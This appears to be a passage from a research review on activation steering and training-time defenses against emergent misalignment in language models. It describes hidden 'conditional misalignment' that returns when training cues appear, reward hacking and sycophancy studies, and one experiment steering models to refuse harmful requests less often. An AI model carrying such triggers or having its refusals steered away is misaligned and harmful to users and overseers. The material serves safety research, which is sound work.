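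They measured how often the model repeated a sentence from an earlier turn almost unchanged, and how many of its four-word sequences had already appeared. Both figures rise in any long conversation because there is more earlier text to match, so they have to be compared with the unsteered model's figures at the same turn.

On Llama, uniform steering caused the most repetition for both traits, the target rule caused less, and the mirror rule caused the least. In the honesty conversations, repetition under the mirror rule was close to that of the unsteered honest model. All three methods kept coherence high in those conversations, so coherence scores alone would not have shown the difference in repetition.

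The compassion conversations degraded more visibly. With uniform steering, coherence declined over the ten turns, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn nine. The target rule caused a smaller rise, and the mirror rule caused almost none. A test of only the first answer would have shown little of this. At high strengths, uniform steering also lengthened single answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, so they take users longer to read even when the text is sound.

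### Use in deployed models

Lu and colleagues describe putting capping into production as an open challenge, and neither they nor Anthropic report using it in a product. The closest thing to a deployment is Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a public research demonstration where visitors can chat with a capped Llama 3.3 70B alongside the uncapped version. It includes examples but no measurements of accuracy or user satisfaction.

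Some production systems read activations. Meek and colleagues cite simple classifiers that use activations to detect misuse such as cybercrime. But reading activations doesn't change the model's output, so these systems provide no evidence about the side effects of editing them.

The extra computing time seems unlikely to be an obstacle. Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token on Llama with or without steering, and the methods differed by about 1%, which is within measurement noise. Steering added 0.3 gigabytes to a baseline memory use of 141.7 gigabytes. They timed one request at a time, so the effect on a commercial server that handles many requests together has not been measured.

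## Finding the source of the damage and reducing it

Steering fewer tokens can limit the damage, but it doesn't explain why editing a token does harm. A large edit may push activations outside the range the later layers learned to process. The model may also be more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, or the trait direction may carry unrelated signals from the residual stream. Researchers have tested a fix for each of these problems.

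### Activations outside their usual range

During training, the later layers only receive activations that the earlier layers produce, and these fill a small part of the space of possible vectors. If steering causes the damage by pushing activations outside this range, capability and coherence should fall slowly at first and then faster as steering gets stronger. Moving the edited activations back toward the range should also repair the text without undoing the change in the trait.

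Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this idea into a formula. They define validity as a number from 0 to 1 for how reliably the later layers can process an activation. At steering strength m, the average validity is:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

The edited activation is closest to its usual range at strength m₀. L sets how far it can move from there before validity drops much, and p sets how steep the drop is. All three have one value for positive strengths and another for negative ones. Capability then depends only on validity, with β and b as constants:

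log-odds of a usable answer = β × D(m) + b

If m₀ is 0, L is 4 and p is 1, validity is 0.94 at a strength of 0.5, 0.8 at 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. Halving the strength from 1 to 0.5 recovers about 70% of the lost validity. In the matching formula for the trait, the effect of steering is nearly proportional to its strength at first, but weakens as validity falls. That would explain why very strong steering toward humor lowered the humor score.

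Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Each question had two prepared answers, one with the trait and one without, and they measured capability as the total probability of the two answers. The curves fitted this measure closely, with R² between 0.96 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). When they applied curves fitted on one set of questions to new questions, R² for steering vectors was still at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was a difference-of-means direction on Qwen, with an R² of 0.37.

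A close fit is weak support for the explanation, though. The formula has eight adjustable numbers, and many other flexible curves with a single peak would probably fit too. Capability sometimes rose slightly under weak steering, which might have been evidence against the theory, but the formula can fit this rise by moving m₀ away from zero. The fit also doesn't directly measure how far activations are from their usual range. A steered model that came to prefer a third, equally good answer would appear to have lost capability.

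Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* because they moved steered activations back toward ordinary ones. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on a billion activations from ordinary text. After steering, they mixed each activation half and half with noise and had the diffusion model clean it up in 20 steps. They tested this on an instruction-tuned Llama 8B with persona vectors for three traits. The cleaned-up activations produced a stronger trait at the same fluency, so the cleanup did more than weaken the steering.

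These tests induced traits instead of removing them, and some of the steering was extreme. The examples Luo and colleagues print for the evil persona have a fluency of only 34 out of 100. In a separate test on sentiment, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. Applying the repair to unsteered activations raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.086, so it might do more damage than it prevents when the steering is gentle.

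The shape of the model's usual range of activations can matter as well as its size. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line moved the model's outputs far from its normal ones, while steering along a path fitted to its activations kept them close. It's unclear whether a trait such as malice has a similar path.

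### Directions that cost more to disturb

Two edits of the same length can do different amounts of damage if the later layers depend more on some directions than on others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activations at an early layer while keeping their length fixed. Small rotations had little effect near the end of the model, but larger ones had more. The model's predictions were up to about 70 times more sensitive to rotations in some directions than in others.

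In Gemma 2 9B, difference-of-means directions for wealth and gender changed later activations more than random directions did at the same angle. Disturbing a trait direction may therefore do more damage because the model uses it. But part of this larger change is the intended effect, and the experiment didn't measure accuracy.

If sensitivity matters, an edit that avoids the sensitive directions should do less damage for the same change in the trait. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, developed a method called COAST to find such an edit. For an original activation h and a trait direction d, COAST looks for the new activation x that solves this problem:

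minimize (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

subject to d·x = target, and length of x = length of h

The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Ideally it would be computed from the model's other features, so that the formula gave the average squared change along them. Since nobody has a full list of those features, Nguyen and colleagues use the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations, which is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. The penalty is then larger in directions where ordinary activations tend to be large.

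Suppose activations have only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have average squares of 9 and 1. The damage from an edit (e₁, e₂) is then measured as 9e₁² + e₂². The trait direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the component along it has to fall by 1. This example drops the fixed-length condition, which would leave only two possible points in two dimensions.

Plain subtraction makes the edit (−0.71, −0.71), which does 5 units of damage. The least damaging edit with the same effect on the trait is about (−0.14, −1.27), which does 1.8 units. It is 28% longer than plain subtraction but does 64% less damage, because nearly all the movement is along the second coordinate, where changes are less damaging.

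Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by making four models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so their results are about adding an unwanted behavior. They measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At equal steering success, accuracy was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with additive steering. The next table instead compares COAST with simple rotation toward the trait direction, which also keeps the activation's length but ignores Σ. All figures are percentages averaged over a range of steering strengths.

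| Model | Steering success, rotation → COAST | Average accuracy, rotation → COAST | GSM8K, rotation → COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 → 52.1 | 65.95 → 65.70 | 67.7 → 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 → 54.8 | 60.10 → 60.43 | 60.3 → 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 → 6.9 | 71.41 → 71.39 | 61.7 → 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 → 19.5 | 71.88 → 72.17 | 83.4 → 85.2 |

COAST and rotation differ in average accuracy by at most a third of a point, so most of COAST's advantage over additive steering must come from what the two methods share. Both preserve the length of activations, and both adjust the target for each token according to how strongly it already aligns with the trait direction. Preserving length helps keep activations in their usual range. The large gain over additive steering therefore supports the explanation that leaving this range causes the damage at least as well as it supports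 the explanation that steering in certain directions does more damage. COAST did improve on rotation's GSM8K accuracy in all four models, which is promising because written mathematics suffers most in other studies, but all four gains come from the same 100 problems. COAST may also improve with more optimization, since the experiments took only one step per edit.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation below −0.9 between their damage measure and accuracy on each benchmark for Qwen2.5 14B. But the data points come from steering at many strengths, and stronger steering both raises the measure and lowers accuracy. The length of the edit alone might correlate with accuracy nearly as well.

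The choice of Σ raises a deeper problem. If the two coordinates in the example average zero, their variances are 9 and 1, so ordinary activations spread widely along the first coordinate. An edit should then move mostly along that coordinate to stay in the usual range, but COAST avoids it. This table gives both costs for three edits that lower the trait component by 1. The last column divides each squared movement by that coordinate's variance, so it measures how unusual the movement is.

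| Edit | COAST cost | Departure from the usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction (−0.71, −0.71) | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| Lowest COAST cost (−0.14, −1.27) | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| Smallest departure (−1.27, −0.14) | 14.6 | 0.20 |

The least harmful edit depends on how the later layers respond to each coordinate, which variance alone doesn't determine. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) makes the general point that high variance implies neither high nor low sensitivity. A matrix built from measured changes in the model's output would avoid the assumption that variance indicates sensitivity.

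### Unrelated signals in the trait direction

Izawa and colleagues attribute the damage to the residual stream, which carries information about facts, places and times. Some of that information may end up in a trait direction taken from the stream. A direction taken from the parts of the model that create the trait should therefore produce the same change with less damage.

They looked for those parts among the attention heads. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together. The search took two steps:

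1. They computed the trait direction before and after each part of each layer, and compared these directions by cosine similarity. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually until one attention layer turned it sharply, and it stayed nearly constant afterwards. This happened at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

2. Within that layer, they took the dot product between each head's contribution to the trait direction and the direction for the whole attention output. The same three heads scored highly for every persona. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, for which they steered three heads in layer 19.

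To check that these heads mattered, they prompted Qwen to show a trait and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero. The trait score fell sharply, which did not happen when they zeroed random heads. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, and the IFEval score did not fall when they zeroed only the heads in layer 20.

They then compared steering at these heads with steering the residual stream. The next table shows the results for suppressing a prompted trait. Each score is an average of how much of the trait a method can remove while keeping coherence at 80 or above, and 100 means complete removal.

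| Model and place of the edit | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating | Humorous | "Loser" | Passionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, stream after MLP | 98.6 | 73.2 | 33.6 | 73.3 | 93.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen, stream after attention | 97.6 | 83.8 | 41.7 | 88.5 | 97.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen, three heads | 100.0 | 90.1 | 62.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 73.5 |
| Llama, stream after MLP | 42.5 | 42.2 | 13.7 | 63.9 | 80.9 | 49.4 |
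| Llama, stream after attention | 54.2 | 52.6 | 41.8 | 80.7 | 89.7 | 59.1 |
| Llama, three heads | 99.8 | 90.6 | 89.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 72.0 |

Steering the heads worked better in every case, and by a wide margin for the safety-related traits in Llama. Izawa and colleagues attribute this to intervening before the signals mix. But because these two models add the attention output to the residual stream, adding a fixed vector to three heads has the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the stream just after attention. The two edits therefore differ only in the vector they add, and the one from the heads leaves out what earlier layers and the other heads contributed to the difference of means.

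This supports the idea that the usual trait direction contains harmful extra signals, but it also means that steering in the residual stream is not inherently harmful. The choice of heads matters too. When Izawa and colleagues also steered two heads whose outputs oppose the trait direction, Llama's score for suppressing the evil persona dropped from 99.8 to 9.4.

If another method removes the same trait with less damage, at least some of the original damage came from the first method rather than from removing the trait. The method includes the vector, where it is applied, and the rule for applying it. The result for the three heads shows that removing malice doesn't necessarily damage coherence, although steering only Llama's residual stream might have suggested that it does. Damage that remains after switching methods doesn't prove that removing the trait causes it, because both methods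 may share a fault.

Steering the heads had a less consistent advantage when Izawa and colleagues amplified traits. For the three safety-related traits in Llama, steering the stream after attention gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence. It also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less when they amplified harmful traits. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, which would make them harder to isolate.

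### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations are mostly compatible. Unrelated signals make an edit larger without changing the trait, which can push activations further outside their usual range. These signals also do more harm if they point in sensitive directions. The main conflict is over edits along high-variance directions, which are damaging according to COAST but relatively safe according to the usual-range explanation.

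An experiment to separate them would use one misaligned model and compare edits that differ in only one respect. Raj has already built suitable control directions. One set is random but has the same length as the trait direction. Another comes from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and a third disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Raj used them to test the effect on behavior, which was near zero for all three sets, but they could equally test the loss of capability:

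- If random edits of the same length lowered GSM8K accuracy as much as the trait direction does, size alone would explain the loss.

- If the trait direction did more harm, the next comparison would be with the vector from the attention heads, scaled to the same length. A smaller loss at the same trait score would point to unrelated signals.

- Two further edits could have the same length and the same effect on the trait, with the rest of each edit in either high-variance or low-variance directions. The difference in accuracy would show whether COAST's matrix gets the costs the right way round.

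If a steered model has lost capability, a weaker edit should be tried first, since every explanation predicts less damage and it needs no new tools. If too much of the trait remains, the next option is a direction built from a few attention heads. This needs no training, and the evidence for it comes from suppressing unwanted traits, though prompts produced the traits in those tests. Other heads may produce the trait in a model misaligned by fine-tuning, so the search for heads and the zeroing test should be repeated on that model.

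Preserving the activation's length is also easy to try, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests rotation slowed generation by at most 2.6%. They edited activations just after normalization, and the benefit may be smaller in the residual stream, where each later layer normalizes its own input. COAST's full matrix has added little to rotation so far. Training a diffusion model takes much more computing time, and the longest of Luo and colleagues' training runs took 5.6 days on one high-end processor.

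## Comparing the costs with those of training-time interventions

Every edit described so far acts on a finished model each time it generates text. When a bad trait comes from fine-tuning, a developer can instead change the training so that the model never learns the trait, or train the model again afterwards on good data. Both approaches avoid the losses caused by disturbing activations during generation, but the training itself may cause other losses.

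### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing steering during generation with steering during training at the same coefficient is not very informative, because the coefficient sets how far each activation moves during generation, but during training it affects how the weights are updated, and the result also depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of steps. To compare the methods fairly, researchers should tune them to leave the same trait score, such as 20, and then measure how much capability and coherence each model lost.

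The comparison must also use the same starting model and training data for both methods. One copy of the model is fine-tuned as usual, picks up the trait, and is then steered while it generates text. The other is fine-tuned with a safeguard in place and then generates text without steering.

The comparison should also measure how well the model learned what the training was meant to teach. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learning rate of zero would prevent emergent misalignment perfectly, but nobody would use it. MMLU can't detect this failure, because a model that learns nothing keeps its old score.

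### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait direction to the activations at every training step:

h′ = h + αd

The researcher stops adding the trait vector after training. A simplified example shows why pushing a model toward malice during training can prevent malice afterward. Suppose the model's activations have a component of 1 along the trait direction, but the model would best predict the bad training data with a component of 5.

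| Added during training | Component at the start, with the addition | Change made by training | Component after removing the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | −2 | −1 |

Without steering, training builds the whole trait into the weights. Steering during training with an addition of 3 supplies most of the trait that the data would otherwise teach, so the weights change less. An addition of 6 supplies more of the trait than the data would teach, so training moves the weights away from it.

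Real training adjusts many weights at once and doesn't reach a perfect fit, but Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026) found the same reversal. They measured the gradient, which shows how a change in each activation would affect the training loss. On malicious training data, the gradient normally pushed toward a larger component along the "evil" direction. When they added that direction to the activations, the gradient pushed toward a smaller one. Adding a random vector of the same length had little effect on the gradient along the evil direction and protected the model much less.

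The method also reduced malice in copies of Qwen2.5-7B that earlier fine-tuning had made malicious, as expected from the last row of the table. However, the weights compensate for everything in the added vector, so if the vector also carries topic or style, training may push the model away from those too.

### Teaching a model 1,000 new facts

To learn new facts, a model has to develop a tendency to state things that its earlier training didn't support. Hallucination involves much the same tendency, so teaching a model true facts can make it hallucinate more. In a 2025 follow-up, the persona-vector researchers used this problem to compare preventative steering with inference-time steering.

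The researchers collected 1,000 facts from after Qwen2.5-7B's training cutoff and turned each into 20 question-and-answer conversations. After fine-tuning, they tested each fact with a new wording of the question. They measured hallucination on 20 other questions, with ten answers to each, and also ran MMLU. They steered all layers with both methods and tried a range of coefficients.

| Model | Hallucination score | Accuracy on new facts | MMLU |
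|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 20 | about 6% | – |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | higher | 93% | – |
| Inference-time steering, coefficient 2.0 | about 20 | 37% | substantially lower |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 1.25 | about 20 | 79% | preserved |

At the same level of hallucination, inference-time steering reduced accuracy on the new facts by 56 percentage points, and preventative steering reduced it by 14. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 87 points from the roughly 6% of answers the model could guess before training. Inference-time steering kept 36% of that gain, while preventative steering kept 84%.

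This comparison meets all the conditions for fairness, but the task is especially hard for inference-time steering. If the hallucination direction partly represents a willingness to state unsupported things, subtracting it should also suppress facts the model has only just learned. Editing every layer may have added to the damage, and a single-layer edit or a cap might have preserved more facts. The researchers didn't score coherence, so it's unclear how many of the lost answers were incoherent text rather than confident errors or admissions of ignorance.

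They also tested preventative steering on harmless data, which matters because developers don't always know whether a dataset is harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct medical answers and, separately, on answers the model had generated itself. MMLU accuracy barely changed. The evil score stayed near zero, but the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their ordinary levels to about zero.

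Preventative steering therefore changes a model even when the data is clean. The lower hallucination score may not be an improvement, because a model that had become reluctant to answer questions could get the same score. That reluctance would probably not show up in MMLU scores, since the test's four options don't include declining to answer.

### An audit with two different starting points

Preventative steering looks less favorable in a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested sycophancy and hallucination directions on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They steered one layer per model and trait, and raised the coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25.

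| | Inference-time steering | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Model it starts from | Original instruction-tuned model | Model fine-tuned on data showing the trait |
| Trait with no steering | 4% to 34% | 89% to 100% |
| Trait at a coefficient of 3 | Below 6% | Partly suppressed, with hallucination still at 70% or more |
| Coherence | Above 89%, except 40% for hallucination on Llama | Flat or slightly rising |
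| MMLU | Not measured | Changed by at most 2.1 points within a sweep |

Inference-time steering appears to remove the trait more effectively than preventative steering and, apart from the one failure on Llama, to do nearly as little harm. But it was applied to original models that showed the trait only weakly, while preventative steering was applied during training on data that induced the trait.

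Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods can't be compared at the same level of remaining trait, because the inference-time results never reach the trait levels of the fine-tuned models. Even if the levels matched, only one of the two models would have been through harmful fine-tuning. The comparison also needs a condition in which the direction is subtracted from the fine-tuned model while it writes. Tang and colleagues already have those models, so adding this condition would require no new training.

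The audit also shows why coefficients are a poor basis for comparison. A preventative coefficient of 1.25 returned hallucination to its ordinary level in the new-facts experiment, but left it above 96% on all three models in the audit. The new-facts experiment steered every layer and trained on true facts, while the audit steered one layer and trained on examples of hallucination.

Coherence stayed flat under preventative steering, which is good evidence that the method doesn't break a model's writing, although each point in the audit comes from a single run. Even so, the models' behavior changed outside the target trait, in how often they complied with harmful requests.

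### Five training-time methods in nine setups

Preventative steering is one of several ways to learn selectively from data that contains both wanted and unwanted behavior. Riché and colleagues compared it with four others:

- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards. The instruction accounts for the bad behavior in the data, so training has less reason to make the model misbehave by default.

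- Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) finds directions for the unwanted concept and ablates them throughout fine-tuning. The model has to learn its task without using them. Once training ends, the ablation does too.

- KL regularization penalizes the model for drifting from its original predictions. The training loss becomes the task loss plus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ. Riché and colleagues applied the penalty on ordinary instruction data that showed neither trait.

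- Inoculation adapters, their own method, use small sets of extra trainable weights called LoRA adapters. One adapter learns only the unwanted trait. The researchers then freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns the task. They discard the first adapter at the end.

Two further versions of the last method use learned gates to control how strongly the frozen adapter acts on each token.

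In each of the nine setups, the training data showed one wanted and one unwanted trait together. In one, Qwen2.5-7B learned from reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. Speaking French was the wanted trait, and emergent misalignment was the unwanted one. To average such different traits, Riché and colleagues put them on a common scale:

wanted trait kept = (method − untrained) / (clean training − untrained)

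unwanted trait learned = (method − untrained) / (ordinary training − untrained)

Clean training uses data with only the wanted trait, and ordinary training uses the mixed data with no safeguard. If the wanted trait rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with clean training and to 0.7 with some method, that method has kept 0.75 of the increase. If the unwanted trait rises from 0 to 0.5 with ordinary training and only to 0.1 with the method, the model has learned 0.2 of that increase. Both fractions are limited to between 0 and 1.

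On average, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. One gated version of the adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The other gated version kept nearly all of the wanted trait and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as preventative steering did. CAFT did worse than these methods, and KL regularization did worst.

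A loss of coherence doesn't explain the good results for inoculation adapters. The basic version and the first gated version were at least as coherent as the model from clean training. The second gated version was less coherent than that model in three setups, but still about as coherent as the model trained without a safeguard, or more so.

The ranking is uncertain because results varied greatly between setups, and the confidence intervals on the averages are too wide to show how much better inoculation adapters are than the best alternatives. The comparison also favored inoculation prompting and preventative steering in the four setups with emergent misalignment, because Riché and colleagues reported the best of three variants for each but tried only one version of the basic inoculation adapter.

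The intervals for those four individual setups are probably too narrow, because Riché and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 48 questions and treated all 480 as independent. If a fifth of the variation lay between questions, each correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide.

CAFT and KL regularization may also do better in other setups. The researchers adapted CAFT to take its directions from the inoculation adapter instead of from a model fine-tuned on the task data. They also chose wanted traits that should carry over to new kinds of prompt, which makes the test harder for KL regularization, a method that discourages change in general. None of the nine setups included inference-time steering, so the results don't show whether any of the training-time methods beats well-tuned steering.

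### How much of the wanted task the model still learns

Training-time methods usually leave the finished model fluent, and their main drawback is weaker learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* by including harmless tasks and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers.

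When the model was trained on example answers, preventative steering prevented emergent misalignment and kept the model coherent. In reinforcement learning, however, adding the evil direction could stop the model from learning the task at all. One likely reason is that the model learns from its own attempts, and it makes no good ones while steered toward malice. KL regularization did poorly on an arithmetic task that required behavior unlike the original model's.

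They also tried mixing ordinary instruction data into the harmful data. Random examples didn't prevent learning, but they gave mediocre protection and made answers less coherent. A more selective version worked best overall. It scored each example by how much worse misaligned models predicted its answer than an aligned model did:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

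The small constant ε prevents very easy examples from dominating the ranking. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which led to more incoherent answers to general questions, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. The method kept coherence relatively high and still let the model learn its task.

Inoculation prompting usually causes small losses on the intended task, but results depend on the model and wording. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. To teach the capitals without the Spanish, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. GPT-4.1 then answered in English, but it also learned to capitalize less reliably. Qwen2.5-7B didn't have this side effect.

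Another paper with the short title *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxicity and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the sycophancy test, most of the effective prompts slightly lowered accuracy on the mathematics task being taught. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective. On clean data, the method caused no significant loss on the tasks themselves. IFEval scores did fall for a model trained on Reddit replies, but not for one trained on code.

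Researchers disagree about whether inoculation weakens the learning of narrow skills that are themselves undesirable, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still learned these skills, while Kaczér and colleagues found that they learned them less well. Weaker learning would help a developer who wants to remove the narrow fault as well, but it would hinder one who needs a model to imitate insecure code for security research.

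Stopping training early is a simpler intervention that also gives up some learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned (2026)* saved models every five steps while fine-tuning them on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model learned of the task. The other two runs kept between 75% and 87%.

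### Repairing a model with good data

More training can often repair a model that is already misaligned. Wang and colleagues, who also suppressed emergent misalignment with feature steering, fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on correct answers for 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code left 0.1% misalignment, which came from one ambiguous answer. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% remained, even though the misalignment had originally come from code data.

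The choice of repair data still mattered, since the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Unrelated good data may therefore suppress the broad misbehavior while leaving more of the tendency to write insecure code.

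In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used training on harmless data and steering to repair Gemma 3 4B after it had learned racial stereotypes about people in photographs. Training reduced misalignment more than steering did, but neither removed it completely. Because the two methods left different levels of misalignment, the result compares their effectiveness rather than their side effects.

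Data that reverses misalignment well doesn't necessarily prevent it when used beforehand. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment (2026)* tested corrected financial and medical answers on Qwen2.5-32B and found them the most effective data for reversing misalignment. But when the model trained on them first and then on risky financial advice, it ended up more misaligned than if it had skipped them.

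### Misbehavior that returns with a trigger

A training-time method can also appear to remove misalignment when certain prompts still trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call this *conditional misalignment* in their paper of the same name. They took models that gave almost no misaligned answers on standard tests and added cues from the training data to the prompts, such as an instruction to format answers as a Python string.

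| Method, model and bad data | Misaligned answers on standard tests | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat, GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chat examples, GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

As the two rows show, mixing in good data hid serious conditional misalignment, while a long round of repair training left very little. The 0.41% rate is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three trained models). The result does not show that a much shorter repair, such as the 35 steps used by Wang and colleagues, would remove conditional misalignment equally well.

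Inoculation prompting can create triggers for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When the same instruction was present later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time. The rate was about 22% if another model had written the training answers. In other experiments, harmless prompts with a similar form and prompts that asked for the opposite behavior also worked as triggers.

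Some prompts make even an ordinary model behave worse, so a test for triggers needs a correction. Riché and colleagues suggest:

trigger strength = (increase in the fine-tuned model) − (increase in the original model)

Each increase is the misalignment under the trigger prompt minus the misalignment under a neutral one. If a trigger prompt raises misalignment from 1% to 9% in the fine-tuned model and from 0% to 3% in the original, the trigger strength is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points.

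In their tests, inoculation prompting created strong triggers, the gated adapters created weaker ones, and the basic inoculation adapter created none that they could detect in three setups. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new triggers for the basic adapter. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since no search can cover every prompt. Direct requests for the bad behavior could still produce it.

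Inference-time steering has a related weakness, because the misalignment stays in the weights and returns whenever someone runs the model without steering. A prompt that strengthens the trait might also overpower a steering vector subtracted at a fixed strength. Researchers should run the same trigger prompts on steered models before concluding that either method is safer.

### How far the trade-off curves differ

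The two curves differ most clearly in the new-facts experiment. Where both methods returned hallucination to its ordinary level, preventative steering reduced accuracy by a quarter as many percentage points as inference-time steering did. The gap will probably be widest on tasks like this one, where the wanted knowledge and the unwanted trait depend on similar activations. It might be much smaller for a model learning a writing style while avoiding malice.

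The gap in general-knowledge loss between inference-time and training-time interventions depends on which inference-time edit is compared. Steering every layer substantially reduced MMLU accuracy in the new-facts experiment, but activation capping caused no clear benchmark loss in the tests by Lu and colleagues. The gap for written mathematics is unknown. GSM8K scores fell by about ten points under Raj's inference-time settings, but the follow-up experiments on preventative steering and the audit used MMLU to measure capability. Running GSM8K on the models already trained for that work would take little compute and help measure the gap.

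In reinforcement learning, inference-time steering may have the advantage, because a safeguard that prevents the model from learning its task reduces capability more than a moderate edit applied afterwards. Inference-time steering is also easier to adjust, since a developer can try a new strength without the additional training run that preventative steering requires.

Scalable adapters combine training with the adjustable strength of steering. *Constitutional adapters (2026)* trained LoRA adapters to resist harmful requests and varied their strength at run time. It compared them with activation steering toward refusal, plotting resistance to attacks against willingness to answer harmless requests. For attacks spread over several turns, the adapters gave a better trade-off at every strength and for every type of attack tested. At least for refusing harmful requests, then, training can improve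 the whole trade-off curve while leaving the strength adjustable. The same comparison for malice, sycophancy or dishonesty would also need to measure coherence and performance on a task with several written steps.

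## Judging whether the costs show that the trait direction is not clean

When steering away from a trait lowers a model's scores in mathematics or fluency, it is natural to suspect that the trait direction was never purely about the trait. The argument has three steps:

1. If a direction carried only the trait, removing it would leave every other ability intact.
2. Removing it harms other abilities.
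3. Therefore the direction carries something besides the trait.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and many of the experiments support the second one. The first is much less certain. A large edit may do harm whatever its direction, because it pushes activations outside their usual range. The model may also use the trait itself for something worth keeping, in which case removing even a perfectly clean direction would do harm.

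### Specific, unique, or free of other content

A direction is specific in effect if steering along it changes the trait much more than steering along a control direction does. It is unique if no other direction would have the same effect. It is free of other content if the vector contains nothing besides the trait, such as a topic, a style or a tendency to refuse.

A vector can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a researcher adds a little of a formal-language direction to a pure malice direction. Subtracting the combined vector would still reduce malice far more than subtracting a random one, so the vector is specific in effect. But it would also make the model less formal, so the vector isn't free of other content. Both the pure and combined vectors reduce malice, so neither is unique.

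Lost capability is evidence only about whether the trait direction carries other content. It doesn't show whether the direction is specific, which depends on how the trait changes, or unique, which depends on whether other vectors would work as well.

### Subtracting the cost of a random edit

The main objection to the argument is that any edit of the same size might have done the same harm. Testing this requires making an edit of the same size along a control direction and measuring the harm it does.

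In a hypothetical example, a model solves 80% of 1,000 mathematics problems. It solves 76% after a researcher subtracts the trait direction, and 77% if the researcher instead makes an edit of the same length in a random direction. Subtracting the trait direction lowers the score by 4 points, but the random edit lowers it by 3, so only 1 point can be attributed to what the trait direction contains.

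Even that point is uncertain. If exactly one of the two steered models is right on 10% of the problems, Miller's formula gives a 95% margin of about 2 points for the difference in their accuracy. Random directions also vary in how much they lower accuracy. If 20 of them lower it by between 1 and 5 points each, a 4-point drop is not unusual. The argument would be much stronger if all 20 lowered it by less than 1 point.

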